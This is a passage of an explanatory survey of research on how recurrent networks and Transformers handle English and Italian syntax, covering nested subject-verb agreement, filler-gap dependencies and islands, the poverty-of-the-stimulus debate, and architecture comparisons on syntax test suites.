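Lakretz and colleagues also tested 61 Italian-speaking students, who read 540 sentences word by word and reported any violation. The students also made more errors on inner verbs than on main verbs when the subjects differed in number, although the main verb is always further from its subject. But they stayed above chance on the inner verb of long nested sentences, and lengthening the inner dependency did not significantly increase the effect of a mismatch between the subjects.

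The comparison with chance is weaker than it looks. The human result was only marginally above chance (p = 0.028), and the researchers computed it from the violations that participants missed. Of the 540 sentences, 180 were acceptable, 180 had the wrong number on a verb, and 180 were fillers with other kinds of violation. If all the fillers contained a violation, two thirds of the sentences were faulty, and a participant who guessed "incorrect" at random two thirds of the time would also beat 50%.

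Lakretz and colleagues suggest that their LSTM and people may differ only in degree. The LSTM could handle one long dependency but failed on two, whereas people can handle two but would probably fail on three.

### Longer sentences but not deeper ones

Long nested sentences are rare in ordinary text, so an LSTM might fail on them for lack of examples. The researchers behind *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* therefore trained networks on artificial languages with plenty of nesting. The grammar has two settings:

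S → NP VP with probability 1 − p₁, or NP S VP with probability p₁
NP → N with probability 1 − p₂, or A NP with probability p₂
VP → V with probability 1 − p₂, or A VP with probability p₂

Each noun N agrees with its own verb V, and A is a filler word without grammatical number. Raising p₁ nests more sentences inside others, while raising p₂ only adds filler words, so depth and length vary independently. The researchers set each to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, producing nine training sets of a million words each. They tested sentences with one to ten nested dependencies and up to 32 filler words between successive nouns and verbs.

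Most of the LSTMs handled a single dependency across gaps longer than any in training. The one trained on the longest and deepest sentences had training gaps of at most 16 filler words and handled gaps of 32. None of the LSTMs systematically handled nesting deeper than in training. Five other recurrent designs failed in the same way, including two with a built-in stack, although the better of the two stack designs was almost perfect on sentences within its training range. Scarce examples therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for networks this small, with at most 32 units per layer.

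In deeply nested sentences, the LSTMs did best on the innermost verbs and sometimes on the outermost one, but poorly on those in the middle. This is consistent with a network that tracks the latest nouns with short-range units and the first noun with a long-range one. People have a similar weakness. They tend to accept sentences with two levels of nesting when the middle verb is missing, but not when one of the other verbs is missing.

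Having few units for number does not by itself limit a network to storing one number at a time; the limit depends on how the network learns to use them. In one of the trained LSTMs, a single unit held the numbers of three nested subjects, recording earlier ones as smaller differences in its activity. A simple scheme that could do this counts plural as +1 and singular as −1. At each new subject, it divides the stored value by 3 and adds the new subject's value. In "The keys that the man holds are", the stored value is 1 after "keys" and 1/3 − 1 = −2/3 after "man". The negative sign calls for the singular "holds". Adding 1 and multiplying by 3 then restores the value to 1, which calls for the plural "are". An LSTM would have to do this last step some other way, because a forget gate can shrink a stored value but not enlarge it.

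### Being able to represent a rule and learning it

Recurrent networks have room for far more nesting than they learn to handle. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) proved this for bracket languages in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*. Their language Dyck-(k, m) consists of properly matched brackets of k kinds, with at most m open at once. It includes "( [ ] )", for example, but not "( [ ) ]". A closing bracket must match its opening bracket much as a verb must match its subject.

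A device that generates this language has to store which brackets are open and in what order. With k kinds and up to m open brackets, there are 1 + k + k² + … + kᵐ possibilities, and telling them apart takes roughly m log₂ k bits. Hewitt and colleagues showed that a recurrent network with finite-precision numbers can do this with memory proportional to m log k, which is within a constant factor of the minimum for any design. For two kinds (singular and plural) and three levels, there are 15 possibilities, which fit into 4 bits, far less than an LSTM with 1,300 units can store.

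The proof constructs suitable weights, but training has to find them from examples by reducing the network's prediction error. On text that rarely nests more than twice, a network that handles ten levels of nesting would have practically the same error as one that handles two, so training would not favour it. Hewitt and colleagues left open which languages of this kind a network can learn efficiently.

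English is also harder than brackets because a bracket is visibly open or closed, whereas a network reading "the man near the cabinet" has to infer that "man" still needs a verb and "cabinet" does not.

*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) draws the same distinction for Transformers. Self-attention can in principle handle nesting of bounded depth, but a trained model may not do so beyond the depths or sentence patterns it has seen. The paper recommends comparing "was" and "were" after beginnings such as "The report that the senators that the journalist interviewed criticised", while switching each noun between singular and plural. Asking a model to continue such a sentence freely is a poor test because many main verbs would be grammatical.

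### Three extra words

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) made this kind of comparison with eight Transformers in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* Four were versions of GPT-2, two were versions of RoBERTa, which, like BERT, fills in hidden words, and two were Italian models. The sentences were nested as in the Italian study, for example "The keys that the man holds are" and the longer "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are".

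On the short version, the English models were nearly perfect on the inner verb, except for one RoBERTa model, which was wrong up to 30% of the time in one condition. The largest GPT-2 was also nearly perfect on the main verb. Adding the three words "near the cabinet" made performance much worse. With a singular inner subject between two plural nouns, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets", all four GPT-2 models chose the wrong inner verb more than half the time. Both RoBERTa models and the English LSTM also fell below chance in the reverse case, with a plural inner subject between two singular nouns. GPT-2 and the LSTM stayed above chance on the main verb, even though it is further from its subject.

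The researchers conclude that Transformers share the LSTM's weakness in recursive processing. But in the condition where GPT-2 failed, the main subject and the nearest noun both match the wrong verb form, so we can't tell which of them caused the errors. GPT-2 also favoured plural verbs in general. The Italian Transformers add little evidence because they were probably undertrained and did badly even on the main verb of the short version.

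### Practice for people and prompts for models

Lampinen objected in 2024 that this comparison with people was unfair. People had received instructions, while the models saw each test sentence with no preparation. In the Italian experiment, people had also completed 40 practice trials at the start of each of two sessions, and they saw after every answer whether they were right. Lampinen therefore gave two versions of Chinchilla either two or eight example sentences before each test. This technique, few-shot prompting, leaves a model's weights unchanged.

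*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* reports that, with two examples, the 7-billion-parameter version did at least as well as people and surpassed them on the more complex sentences. The 70-billion-parameter version did better than people on almost all the nested structures. Both improved significantly with eight examples. Lampinen also looked at how people's performance developed and found, according to Millière, that even trained participants seem to be near chance the first few times they meet the difficult structures.

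This reply undermines the claim that people have an ability that Transformers lack. A model can hardly learn to handle nesting from two sentences, so it must already have had much of the ability. The prompt probably showed it what kind of sentence to expect. However, the result doesn't show that GPT-2 would have passed with the same help. Even the smaller Chinchilla has more than four times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, so size and training may account for part of the difference.

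Choosing a verb form is also easier than understanding a nested sentence. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) introduced a test with 360 center-embedded sentences at six levels of complexity and 9,720 questions about them. Each plausible sentence has an implausible counterpart with the same structure, so a model cannot answer every question just by knowing who usually does what. All six models did worse as complexity rose, and the gap between plausible and implausible sentences widened to a median of more than 25 points. Models that reason step by step were more accurate but still sometimes chose the plausible answer over the one the syntax required. Most people would also fail to understand the most deeply nested sentences, so the growing influence of plausibility is more informative than the drop in accuracy.

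### Do different kinds of agreement share units?

It is harder to say whether Transformers have anything like the LSTM's number units. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for units that respond to grammatical errors in seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets of minimal pairs, they selected the 1% of units whose activity differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When they selected units separately on two halves of a set, 63% to 95% of the units were the same. Removing the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units, but the average drop ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in Gemma 3.

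Subject-verb, pronoun-antecedent, and determiner-noun agreement (as in "these books") shared some of the same units. Each kind's average overlap with the other two was 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% for constructions that do not involve agreement. The researchers conclude that agreement is a real category within the models.

In a control experiment, the researchers replaced nouns or verbs to make sentences odd in meaning but still grammatical. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, close to the lowest overlap between kinds of agreement. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to unexpected words in general. The study also always selected 1% of the units, so it cannot show that agreement depends on as few of them as in the LSTM. It did not examine long or nested dependencies separately.

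### Attraction errors that people do not make

If Transformers tracked subjects the way people do, the same nouns should mislead both. In the reading experiments of Wagers and colleagues, a distracting noun reliably affected reading only when the subject was singular and the verb wrongly plural. People read "were" faster in "The slogan on the posters were" than in "The slogan on the poster were", but "posters" did not noticeably slow them at the correct verb "was". An adequate model of human reading must reproduce both the effect and its absence in the other conditions.

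For prepositional phrases like these, the eleven Transformers that von der Malsburg and Padó tested came close to matching human readers. A plural "posters" reduced the surprisal of the wrong verb by about 2.4 bits and hardly changed that of the correct verb. The reported averages imply that the correct verb was about 150 times as probable as the wrong one without a misleading noun, and about 30 times as probable with one. Nine of the models also showed a weaker effect after plural subjects ("The slogans on the poster was"), where the reading experiment had found none. Von der Malsburg and Padó give this mismatch little weight because few experiments have tested such sentences and two studies of speech production did find an effect.

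The models no longer matched people in relative clauses such as "The marines who the officer want to promote", where the distracting noun is the main subject. Most models showed the human effect, but also effects that people do not show. In ten of the eleven models, the correct verb in "who the officers want" was less surprising after "The marine" than after "The marines". The mismatching noun thus made the correct verb easier to predict, whereas interference between the nouns should make it harder. The larger models came no closer to the human pattern.

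Von der Malsburg and Padó suggest that the difference may arise because people have to retrieve the subject from a limited memory, while a Transformer has access to the whole preceding text. They also consider whether models show attraction effects only because their training text contains writers' attraction errors. That would help explain why models from the same family resembled one another more than models from different families did, but nobody has yet checked the training texts for such errors.

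## Questions and relative clauses: linking a fronted phrase to its gap

In a filler-gap dependency such as "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", the filler "what" stands for the missing object of "devoured". To predict such sentences well, a language model has to anticipate the gap, sometimes several clauses after the filler. In 2018, two LSTMs anticipated gaps in embedded questions and seemed to have learned some of English's limits on fronting. In later tests, the ability was less consistent, and linguists still disagree about what it implies for how children learn grammar.

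### Four versions of a sentence

Because a filler needs a gap and a gap needs a filler, Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018) tested both directions in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* by writing four versions of each sentence:

| | Sentence | Filler | Gap | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. | no | no | yes |
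| B | I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. | yes | no | no |
| C | I know that the lion devoured at sunrise. | no | yes | no |
| D | I know what the lion devoured at sunrise. | yes | yes | yes |

The verb has to be one that needs an object. With "ate" instead of "devoured", version C would be grammatical.

When the object is present, a filler should make the sentence more surprising, so S(B) − S(A) should be positive. When the object is missing, a filler should make the sentence less surprising, so S(D) − S(C) should be negative. The interaction score combines the two:

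score = [S(B) − S(A)] − [S(D) − S(C)]

Suppose "at sunrise" has a surprisal of 14 bits in C and 9 bits in D, and "a gazelle" has a surprisal of 12 bits in A and 14 bits in B. The filler then lowers surprisal by 5 bits at the gap and raises it by 2 bits at the filled position, so the score is 2 − (−5) = 7 bits. Adding "what" makes the gap 2⁵ = 32 times as likely and the object a quarter as likely, so the odds of a gap against an object rise by a factor of 128.

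Each subtraction compares the same words after two different beginnings, so the rarity of "gazelle" and the shorter length of sentences with a gap don't affect the result. A model whose predictions don't depend on the filler scores zero.

The 2018 study measured surprisal just after the object position and over the whole embedded clause. Later studies usually measure it at the object itself, where an unneeded filler should first have an effect. That effect may be small because a later gap can still make the sentence grammatical, as in "I know what the lion devoured a gazelle with at sunrise". Kobzeva, Arehalli and colleagues (2025), in *Learning filler-gap dependencies with neural language models*, therefore put more trust in the increase in surprisal from a missing filler than in the increase from an unneeded one.

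The combined score can also be high when the model has learned only one direction. If a missing filler adds 7 bits of surprisal and an unneeded one adds none, the score is 7. It is also 7 if the values are 9 and −2, where the second has the wrong sign. Ozaki, Yurovsky and Levin (2022), in *How well do LSTM language models learn filler-gap dependencies?*, recommended checking that the effect "flips", meaning that a filler raises surprisal when there is no gap and lowers it when there is one.

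### What the LSTMs learned about gaps

Wilcox and colleagues tested Google's large LSTM and the English LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues, both of which researchers had already used to study agreement. In their 21 sets of sentences, the gap was the subject, the object or the object of a preposition. Both networks had clearly positive scores in all three positions, whereas a 5-gram model scored exactly zero.

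The researchers then moved the filler further from the gap by adding up to 12 words to the subject of the embedded clause, which had little or no effect on the scores. The LSTMs also tended to link a filler to only one gap. In "I know what devoured at sunrise", where both the subject and the object are missing, the score at the second gap was much lower.

Ozaki and colleagues reanalysed the data, measuring surprisal at the filled object or right after the gap, and found the flip in both networks and all three positions. This is better evidence than the original score because it shows that the LSTMs had learned both directions. When surprisal was measured over the whole embedded clause, however, only Google's model showed the flip, and only for subject gaps. Ozaki and colleagues attribute this to word frequency and other influences on surprisal, which accumulate over longer stretches of text.

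Grammar sets no limit on the number of clauses between a filler and its gap. *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (Wilcox, Levy and Futrell, 2019) reported that LSTMs can maintain the dependency through an unbounded number of embedded clauses. No finite test can show this, and a later experiment by Kobzeva and colleagues found a limit that human grammar lacks. They trained or reused an LSTM and a small GPT-2 for English and for Norwegian, with about 100 million words of Wikipedia text for each language. They placed the gap one to five clauses deep and either included or omitted the optional "that", as in "He knows what she thought (that) the student used on the exam".

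Without "that", the effects of the filler shrank slowly and mostly persisted to a depth of four clauses, though GPT-2's were close to zero at four and five. With "that", they fell sharply in the second clause and kept falling with nearly every additional clause. People don't seem to have this difficulty. In a 2016 study with two levels of embedding, an overt "that" did not lower their ratings of such questions. The researchers suspect that writers tend to leave out "that" in long questions, so the networks saw few examples with it. If so, the networks had learned which word sequences usually occur between a filler and its gap rather than a rule about clauses.

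### Testing for islands

English allows "I know what the librarian placed on the shelf" but not "I know what the patron got mad after the librarian placed on the shelf". The "after" clause is an island, a part of a sentence from which a phrase cannot be fronted. The linguist John Robert Ross described several kinds of islands in 1967. Islands interest researchers because children hear the sentences people say but are rarely told which sentences are impossible.

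Island tests use the same four versions and the same score, with the object position inside the island. If a network has learned the restriction, a filler outside the island should have little effect on its predictions inside the island. For example, the score might be 7 bits in an ordinary clause but 1.5 in the clause with "after", where a missing filler adds 1 bit and an unneeded one adds 0.5. If the island makes all four versions harder to predict by the same amount, the added difficulty cancels out.

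Wilcox and colleagues tested four kinds of island in 2018:

| Island | Example (ungrammatical) | Google's LSTM | LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause with "whether" | I know what Alex said whether your friend devoured at the party. | lower score | lower, but not reliably lower than with "that" |
| Adverbial clause | I know what the patron got mad after the librarian placed on the shelf. | lower score | lower score |
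| Relative clause | I know who the family bought the painting that depicted last year. | lower in three of four comparisons | lower in all four |
| Phrase inside a subject | I know who the painting by fetched a high price at auction. | no reduction | lower, but also where English allows a gap |

The last row shows why a test for islands needs a suitable comparison. English allows "I know who the family bought the painting by last year", where the "by" phrase belongs to an object. The smaller LSTM had a lower score there too, so it treated all such phrases as islands, while Google's LSTM treated none of them as islands. The 2019 follow-up found that LSTMs had also learned restrictions on fronting part of a noun phrase and, to a degree, on fronting from one half of a coordination, but they failed with clauses that serve as subjects.

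A network might score lower in islands because it loses information in complicated clauses, not because it has learned a rule about gaps. Wilcox, Levy and Futrell tested this explanation by checking whether expectations about gender carried into islands. In LSTMs some of them did, so islands did not block all earlier information. This supports a restriction specific to fillers and gaps, although gender may be easier to retain for other reasons.

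In 2018, the researchers counted any significant reduction in the score as learning, since people also judge many island violations by degrees. *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (Howitt, Nair and colleagues, 2024) also applied a stricter standard, under which a filler must have no detectable effect inside the island in either direction. The LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues did not meet this standard for any construction tested in that paper.

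### Difficulty, agreement through the gap, and frequency

Chowdhury and Zamparelli (2018) were more sceptical. Their recurrent networks gave low probabilities to island violations, but similarly low ones to yes-no questions, which have no fronted question word and so cannot violate an island. The researchers concluded that the networks were responding to the sentence's growing complexity and the position of its parts, and had not learned the island rules or that the dependency is unbounded.

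Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021), in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, replied that a sentence's total probability is a poor measure of whether it is grammatical. A network might have learned the island rule and still assign low probability to some yes-no questions for unrelated reasons. The earlier study had also pointed out that Google's LSTM had a lower score with "whether" than with "that", although the sentences are equally complex. The reply is convincing for difficulty that affects all four versions alike, but weaker for difficulty that makes a network forget the filler, which only controls such as the gender test can address.

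Another objection is that a network can score well by registering only that there was a filler, while retaining little else about it. In "which lawyer I think was", the verb after the gap must agree with "lawyer", so the network also needs the filler's number. In 2020, Chaves tested such sentences, both alone and with Da Costa. According to Ozaki and colleagues' summary of the results, language models became less sensitive to a wrong verb form as more clauses separated the filler from the verb. Chaves also argued that some English islands have exceptions that the networks had not learned.

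Most of this evidence comes from embedded questions. Ozaki and colleagues also tested other filler-gap constructions: clefts ("It was Anna that Kevin talked to"), comparatives, sentences like "Thomas was difficult to persuade", and topicalization, which fronts a phrase for emphasis ("These snacks, Mary bought today"). They wrote 1,200 sentences, each in four versions, for every data set. The same two LSTMs did best on embedded questions and worst on topicalization, where the fronted phrase often made a gap more surprising.

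The ranking broadly followed how common the constructions are. In a corpus of Wall Street Journal articles, the correlation between frequency and learning ranged in strength from 0.65 to 0.86, depending on the network and the measure. In the Brown corpus, a more varied collection of older texts, it ranged from only 0.13 to 0.52. The researchers did not test for significance because they had only five constructions. With so few, a correlation needs a strength of about 0.88 to be significant by the usual standard, and none of these reached it.

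The ranking also depends on the test sentences. Ozaki and colleagues tested the LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues on sentences like "Thomas was difficult to persuade" and found no significant interaction. Howitt and colleagues tested the same network on their own sentences of this type and found a larger interaction than for embedded questions or clefts. Frequency probably matters, but these data cannot show how much.

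### Teaching one construction and testing another

Linguists have long argued that questions, clefts and topicalization share a mechanism. A learner with this mechanism should be able to apply what it learns from one construction to the others. Howitt and colleagues tested this by retraining the LSTM twice on its original Wikipedia text, once with 864 added sentences based on clefts and once with 864 based on topicalization. Half of the added sentences had a filler and a gap, and half had neither. The table shows the interaction in sentences without islands. In their analysis, a negative value means that the model associates fillers with gaps, as it should.

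| Construction | Original LSTM | With added clefts | With added topicalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know what Mary bought today | −0.91 | −0.95 | −1.13 |
| It is these snacks that Mary bought today | −0.95 | −1.02 | −0.61 |
| These snacks are tough to buy here | −1.89 | −1.88 | −1.87 |
| These snacks, Mary bought today | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Training on clefts did not help with topicalization. When trained on topicalization itself, the network learned only one direction of the dependency. A fronted phrase made a gap less surprising, but it also made a filled object less surprising. The network assigned lower surprisal to "the cheese" in "The snacks, Mary bought the cheese last week" than in "In fact, Mary bought the cheese last week", although only the second sentence is grammatical.

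The island results also confirm the weakness of the combined score. By that score, the original LSTM had learned the island restriction for clefts. But when the researchers separated the two directions, an unneeded filler had practically the same effect inside and outside the island. In both places it made the filled object less surprising, which is the wrong direction. The combined score had hidden this because the results at gaps were good.

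Howitt and colleagues conclude that the network learns each construction separately and that models of language learning need specific linguistic biases. The experiment only moderately supports these conclusions. The original LSTM already handled simple clefts, and the extra examples hardly changed its score on them, so there was little new knowledge to transfer. The added sentences also made up less than 1/3,000 of the training text. Differences such as the weaker result for clefts after training on topicalization may be due to chance, since each retraining was run only once.

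### The poverty of the stimulus

Filler-gap dependencies have become a test case for the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, an old argument about innate knowledge. If people end up knowing a rule of grammar that a learner without linguistic biases could not have worked out from the language children hear, then children must bring some bias of their own to the task. Islands were long among linguists' favourite examples.

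The second premise is hard to check by searching a corpus, because a learner might use indirect evidence that a researcher overlooks. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy proposed training a learner and seeing what it picks up. They consider neural networks suitable because the networks start from random weights and their design is not specific to language, with similar networks having been used for handwriting and stock prices.

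They tested four networks and estimated how long a person hearing 30,000 words a day would take to encounter as much language as each was trained on. The LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues was trained on about as many words as an eight-year-old has heard. Google's LSTM was trained on a lifetime's worth, GPT-2 on about ten lifetimes' worth and GPT-3 on about a hundred. All four had learned the basic dependency in both directions, and the researchers report that the networks had also learned most of the island constraints. The smallest did about as well as GPT-3, so its success did not depend on a superhuman amount of text. They conclude that, for this dependency, the results are evidence against the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

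Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2022), in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, answered with sentences in which a second gap makes a gap inside an island acceptable. "I know who Mary's talking to insulted John" is ungrammatical because the gap after "to" is inside a subject. "I know who Mary's talking to insulted" is grammatical because removing "John" leaves a second gap after "insulted". The first gap is called a parasitic gap because it depends on the second. Similarly, both halves of the coordination in "I know who Mary talked to yesterday and will insult tomorrow" have a gap, which linguists call across-the-board movement. With a gap in the first half only, the sentence would be ungrammatical.

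The researchers first compared the two continuations directly. After "I know who Mary's talking to insulted", a model should prefer a word like "yesterday", which reveals a gap, to a name like "John". In their examples of both constructions, all four networks preferred the ungrammatical continuation. But a name may be a more frequent continuation for unrelated reasons, so they then used the four-version comparison on 6,144 sets of sentences with parasitic gaps and 5,552 with coordination. A network passed if a filler shifted its preference towards a gap.

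On this measure, GPT-3 passed about 98% of the sets with parasitic gaps, and the other networks passed 69% to 88%. With coordination, the range was 90% to 99%. Lan and colleagues still count this as failure, because many of the errors were on simple sentences with common words and clear human judgements.

The direct comparison is stricter than the four-version comparison. Suppose "John" is 100 times as probable as "yesterday" without a filler and ten times as probable with one. The network then passes the four-version comparison but fails the direct one, because it still gives the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability. The direct comparison is therefore too strict if names are common in that position, and the four-version comparison is too lenient if any shift in the right direction counts as a pass. Lan and colleagues also compared the networks with a standard of no errors rather than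 with people's scores on the same sentences, although people make some errors even on simple agreement.

To test whether the failures came from the network or its training text, the researchers retrained the smallest LSTM with 5,440 extra sentences containing parasitic gaps, and with 2,980 for coordination. They reserved certain word combinations for the test. The pass rate rose from 77% to 100% for parasitic gaps and from 88% to 98% for coordination. Because the network could learn the patterns from richer text, they tentatively conclude that ordinary text contains too little evidence of them. People learn these patterns anyway, so on this view they must have a linguistic bias.

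This inference is not conclusive. The extra sentences came from the same templates as the test sentences, so the LSTM may have learned a few sentence frames instead of a general rule about double gaps. A better learner without linguistic biases might also have learned more from the original text, as a better-trained LSTM of the same size did for agreement. Lan and colleagues accept that a future learner without such biases could succeed where theirs failed, but consider it unlikely.

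More recent models give mixed results. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) extended the direct comparison to eight models, and all but LLaMA preferred the ungrammatical sentence in the vast majority of pairs. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) examined models' judgements of parasitic gaps and found GPT-4 nearly perfect in English and strong in Norwegian. Large models can thus learn at least some of these patterns. But this doesn't settle the argument about children, because such models are trained on far more language than any child hears, possibly including linguists' examples of parasitic gaps.

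Positive results, if they hold up, are also stronger evidence than negative ones. If a network without linguistic biases learns a rule from as much language as a child receives, the rule can be learned without those biases. A failure may be due to either the data or the network. The dispute is mostly about whether the positive results hold up.

### What Norwegian allows and English forbids

Comparing languages can separate two explanations of island effects. If networks lose track of fillers in complicated clauses, they should do so in every language, but if they learn island restrictions from text, the effects should differ where the languages do. For example, "That was the book that I wondered whether he had read" is ungrammatical in English, but the equivalent sentence is acceptable in Norwegian, which allows gaps in some embedded questions. Both languages forbid gaps inside subjects.

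Kobzeva and colleagues tested this with the networks they had used for deeply embedded gaps. They also tested relative clauses, but only in Norwegian, because the English word "that" introduces both relative clauses and ordinary embedded clauses and so cannot reliably distinguish sentences with a filler from those without one. Norwegian uses "som" for relative clauses and "at" for ordinary embedded clauses.

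The networks succeeded with subject islands, which both languages have. In one experiment on embedded questions, they also captured the difference between the languages, which is hard to explain by complexity alone. In another experiment, the English networks treated some forbidden gaps as possible. The researchers conclude that the evidence does not yet show that filler-gap dependencies and islands can be learned without biases specific to language.

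That summary is fair for these networks, but their errors vary in form. The networks were too restrictive with "that", failing to extend a pattern to deeper clauses, and too permissive with some English questions. A single added preference, such as one for simpler structures, would not obviously correct both.

### Do the constructions share one mechanism?

Surprisal scores don't show how a model makes its predictions, so two models could have the same scores even if one used a single mechanism for all filler-gap constructions and the other used a separate one for each. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tests for a shared mechanism by changing a model's internal state while it processes a sentence.

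They used pairs such as "I know who the man liked", which can end there, and "I know that the man liked", which needs an object such as "him". At a given word and layer, the model represents the first sentence by a vector s and the second by a vector b. A method called distributed alignment search finds a direction a, a vector of length 1, and replaces b with

b′ = b + a (a · (s − b))

The dot product measures how far the two states differ along a, and b changes only in that direction. The search adjusts a, but not the model's weights, until the model predicts a full stop instead of "him", as though the second sentence contained a filler.

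The researchers measured the effect as a change in log odds. If "him" is 20 times as probable as the full stop before the intervention, and the full stop is 5 times as probable as "him" afterwards, the odds have changed by a factor of 100 and the effect is ln 100 ≈ 4.6. If a direction found in embedded questions also has a large effect in clefts, the model probably uses some of the same mechanisms for both.

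Boguraev and colleagues applied this to seven constructions in Pythia, a family of open Transformers, and mainly report results for the version with 1.4 billion parameters. They searched for a direction using all but one of the constructions, then tested it on the one left out. In sentences with one clause, the effects were significantly larger than in two control tasks at every word position. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other used the same two continuations, a full stop or "him", after verbs that do or do not need an object, so a direction that merely made full stops more likely would have worked there too.

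The sharing was only partial. Directions transferred better when both fillers were people or both were things, although the grammar of these constructions does not depend on that distinction. Frequent constructions tended to be better sources of transfer and rare ones better recipients, with exceptions such as relative clauses, which were the most frequent construction but transferred little to the others. The researchers think this is because relative clauses share few features with the rarer constructions.

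Transfer was also weak between sentences of different depth. A direction from one-clause sentences worked at the beginning of two-clause sentences, where the model did not yet have the information to distinguish the two types. It lost most of its effect at the first verb and recovered some of it by the last verb. The result is therefore limited evidence about long-range dependencies, since the best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from sentences in which the filler and the gap are close together.

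These findings do not necessarily contradict those of Howitt and colleagues, because the experiments tested different things. Howitt and colleagues asked whether extra training on one construction helps a small LSTM learn another, while Boguraev and colleagues examined a much larger Transformer already trained on web-scale text. A model could learn constructions separately at first and only later process them in similar ways.

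Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, followed this development in a small GPT-2 trained on the 100 million words of the BabyLM contest, which include transcribed speech to children, dialogue and subtitles. They searched for directions in copies of the model saved at successive stages of training, and tested ordinary questions and topicalization. At the end of training, the effect was about 10.6 within questions and 9.8 within topicalization. The effect was weaker but still substantial when directions were transferred between constructions, at 7.8 from topicalization to questions and 6.2 from questions to topicalization.

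Desai and Nair had predicted the opposite asymmetry, because questions are much more common. They suggest that the model's representation of questions had become too specialized to transfer well. The difference between the two directions disappeared in copies of the model trained for longer.

The effects were close to zero after 1 million words of training and only about 3 after 10 million words, roughly the amount children encounter between the ages of two and five. They passed 8, which Desai and Nair regard as strong, after about 50 million. Children seem to be sensitive to filler-gap dependencies at around 18 months, so they conclude that the model needs far more language than a child does. They also cite a 2025 study by Chang and colleagues, which found that BabyLM models had only partially learned fillers, gaps and islands, with large differences between types of island.

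The comparison with children is indirect, because researchers have no established way to relate a shift in a network's log odds to an infant's behaviour. The threshold of 8 also comes from a different family of models. Desai and Nair acknowledge that punctuation may have influenced the results, since the test relied on the model's predictions of full stops and question marks. The finding that the effect grows slowly between 1 and 100 million words is more secure, because it is based on copies of the same model tested on the same sentences.

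## Comparing architectures, and models that build trees

Most of the experiments so far tested sequential models on one construction at a time. In 2020, Hu and colleagues compared several architectures on 34 suites of English test sentences. A network that builds a phrase-structure tree as it generates a sentence did better than an LSTM trained on the same text, although it was worse at predicting words. Researchers have since added trees to Transformers with up to a billion parameters. At that size, trees still improve scores on syntax tests, but by much less than in smaller models. On other tasks, adding meaningless tokens helps about as much as adding trees.

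### Several inequalities at once

Each suite has about 20 to 30 items, and most items consist of four versions of a sentence. A model passes an item only if its surprisals satisfy every inequality that the suite specifies. One suite uses sentences like "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". Readers tend to take "kicked" as the main verb and stumble at "found", where it becomes clear that somebody kicked the child. Psycholinguists call this a garden-path effect. The four versions differ only in the words before "in the chaos found":

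| Version | Beginning |
|---|---|
| A | The child kicked … |
| B | The child forgotten … |
| C | The child who was kicked … |
| D | The child who was forgotten … |

Only A is misleading, because "forgotten" cannot be a main verb here and "who was" announces a relative clause. If S is the surprisal of "found", the model has to satisfy

S(A) > S(B),  S(A) > S(C)  and  S(A) − S(B) > S(C) − S(D)

Suppose S is 14 bits in A, 10 in B, 9 in C and 8 in D. The model passes, because replacing "kicked" with "forgotten" lowers S by 4 bits in the ambiguous sentence but by only 1 bit where "who was" has already removed the ambiguity. If S were 4 bits in D, the model would fail, even though S would still be highest in A. The replacement would then lower S by 5 bits where nothing is ambiguous, so the model might simply associate "forgotten" with "found".

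Random surprisals would pass this test between 25% and 33% of the time, because all three inequalities always hold in 6 of the 24 possible orderings and hold for some values in 2 more. The paper puts the chance slightly below 25% for this suite and at about 25% on average over all suites.

Hu and colleagues sort the suites into six groups:

| Group | Suites | What a model has to do |
|---|---|---|
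| Agreement | 3 | Predict whether a verb is singular or plural |
| Licensing | 10 | Predict words like "any" and "themselves" only where an earlier word permits them |
| Garden-path effects | 6 | Give a higher surprisal where a tempting first reading turns out to be wrong |
| Gross syntactic expectation | 4 | Predict a second clause after one that begins with a word like "although" |
| Center embedding | 2 | Predict verbs in the reverse order of their subjects |
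| Long-distance dependencies | 8 | Link fillers to gaps, and match the two halves of sentences like "What the worker did was board the plane" |

These counts add up to 33, one fewer than the paper's total. The center-embedding suites compare "The painting that the artist painted deteriorated" with a version in which the verbs are swapped. A model needs to know that artists paint and paintings deteriorate, so these suites test knowledge of meaning as well as word order. Altogether, the suites touch on 16 of the 47 phenomena in an introductory syntax textbook. They later became part of SyntaxGym, a toolkit for running the same tests on new models.

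### Architecture against data

Earlier studies had varied either the architecture or the amount of text. Hu and colleagues varied both. They took newswire text and made four corpora of 1, 5, 14 and 42 million tokens, each contained in the next. On each corpus they trained five kinds of model:

- an LSTM with two layers of 256 units
- an ordered-neuron LSTM, whose gates encourage some units to change more slowly than others, as information about a large phrase does
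- a recurrent neural network grammar, or RNNG, which generates words and tree together and learned from trees that an automatic parser had produced
- a Transformer with the design of GPT-2
- a 5-gram model

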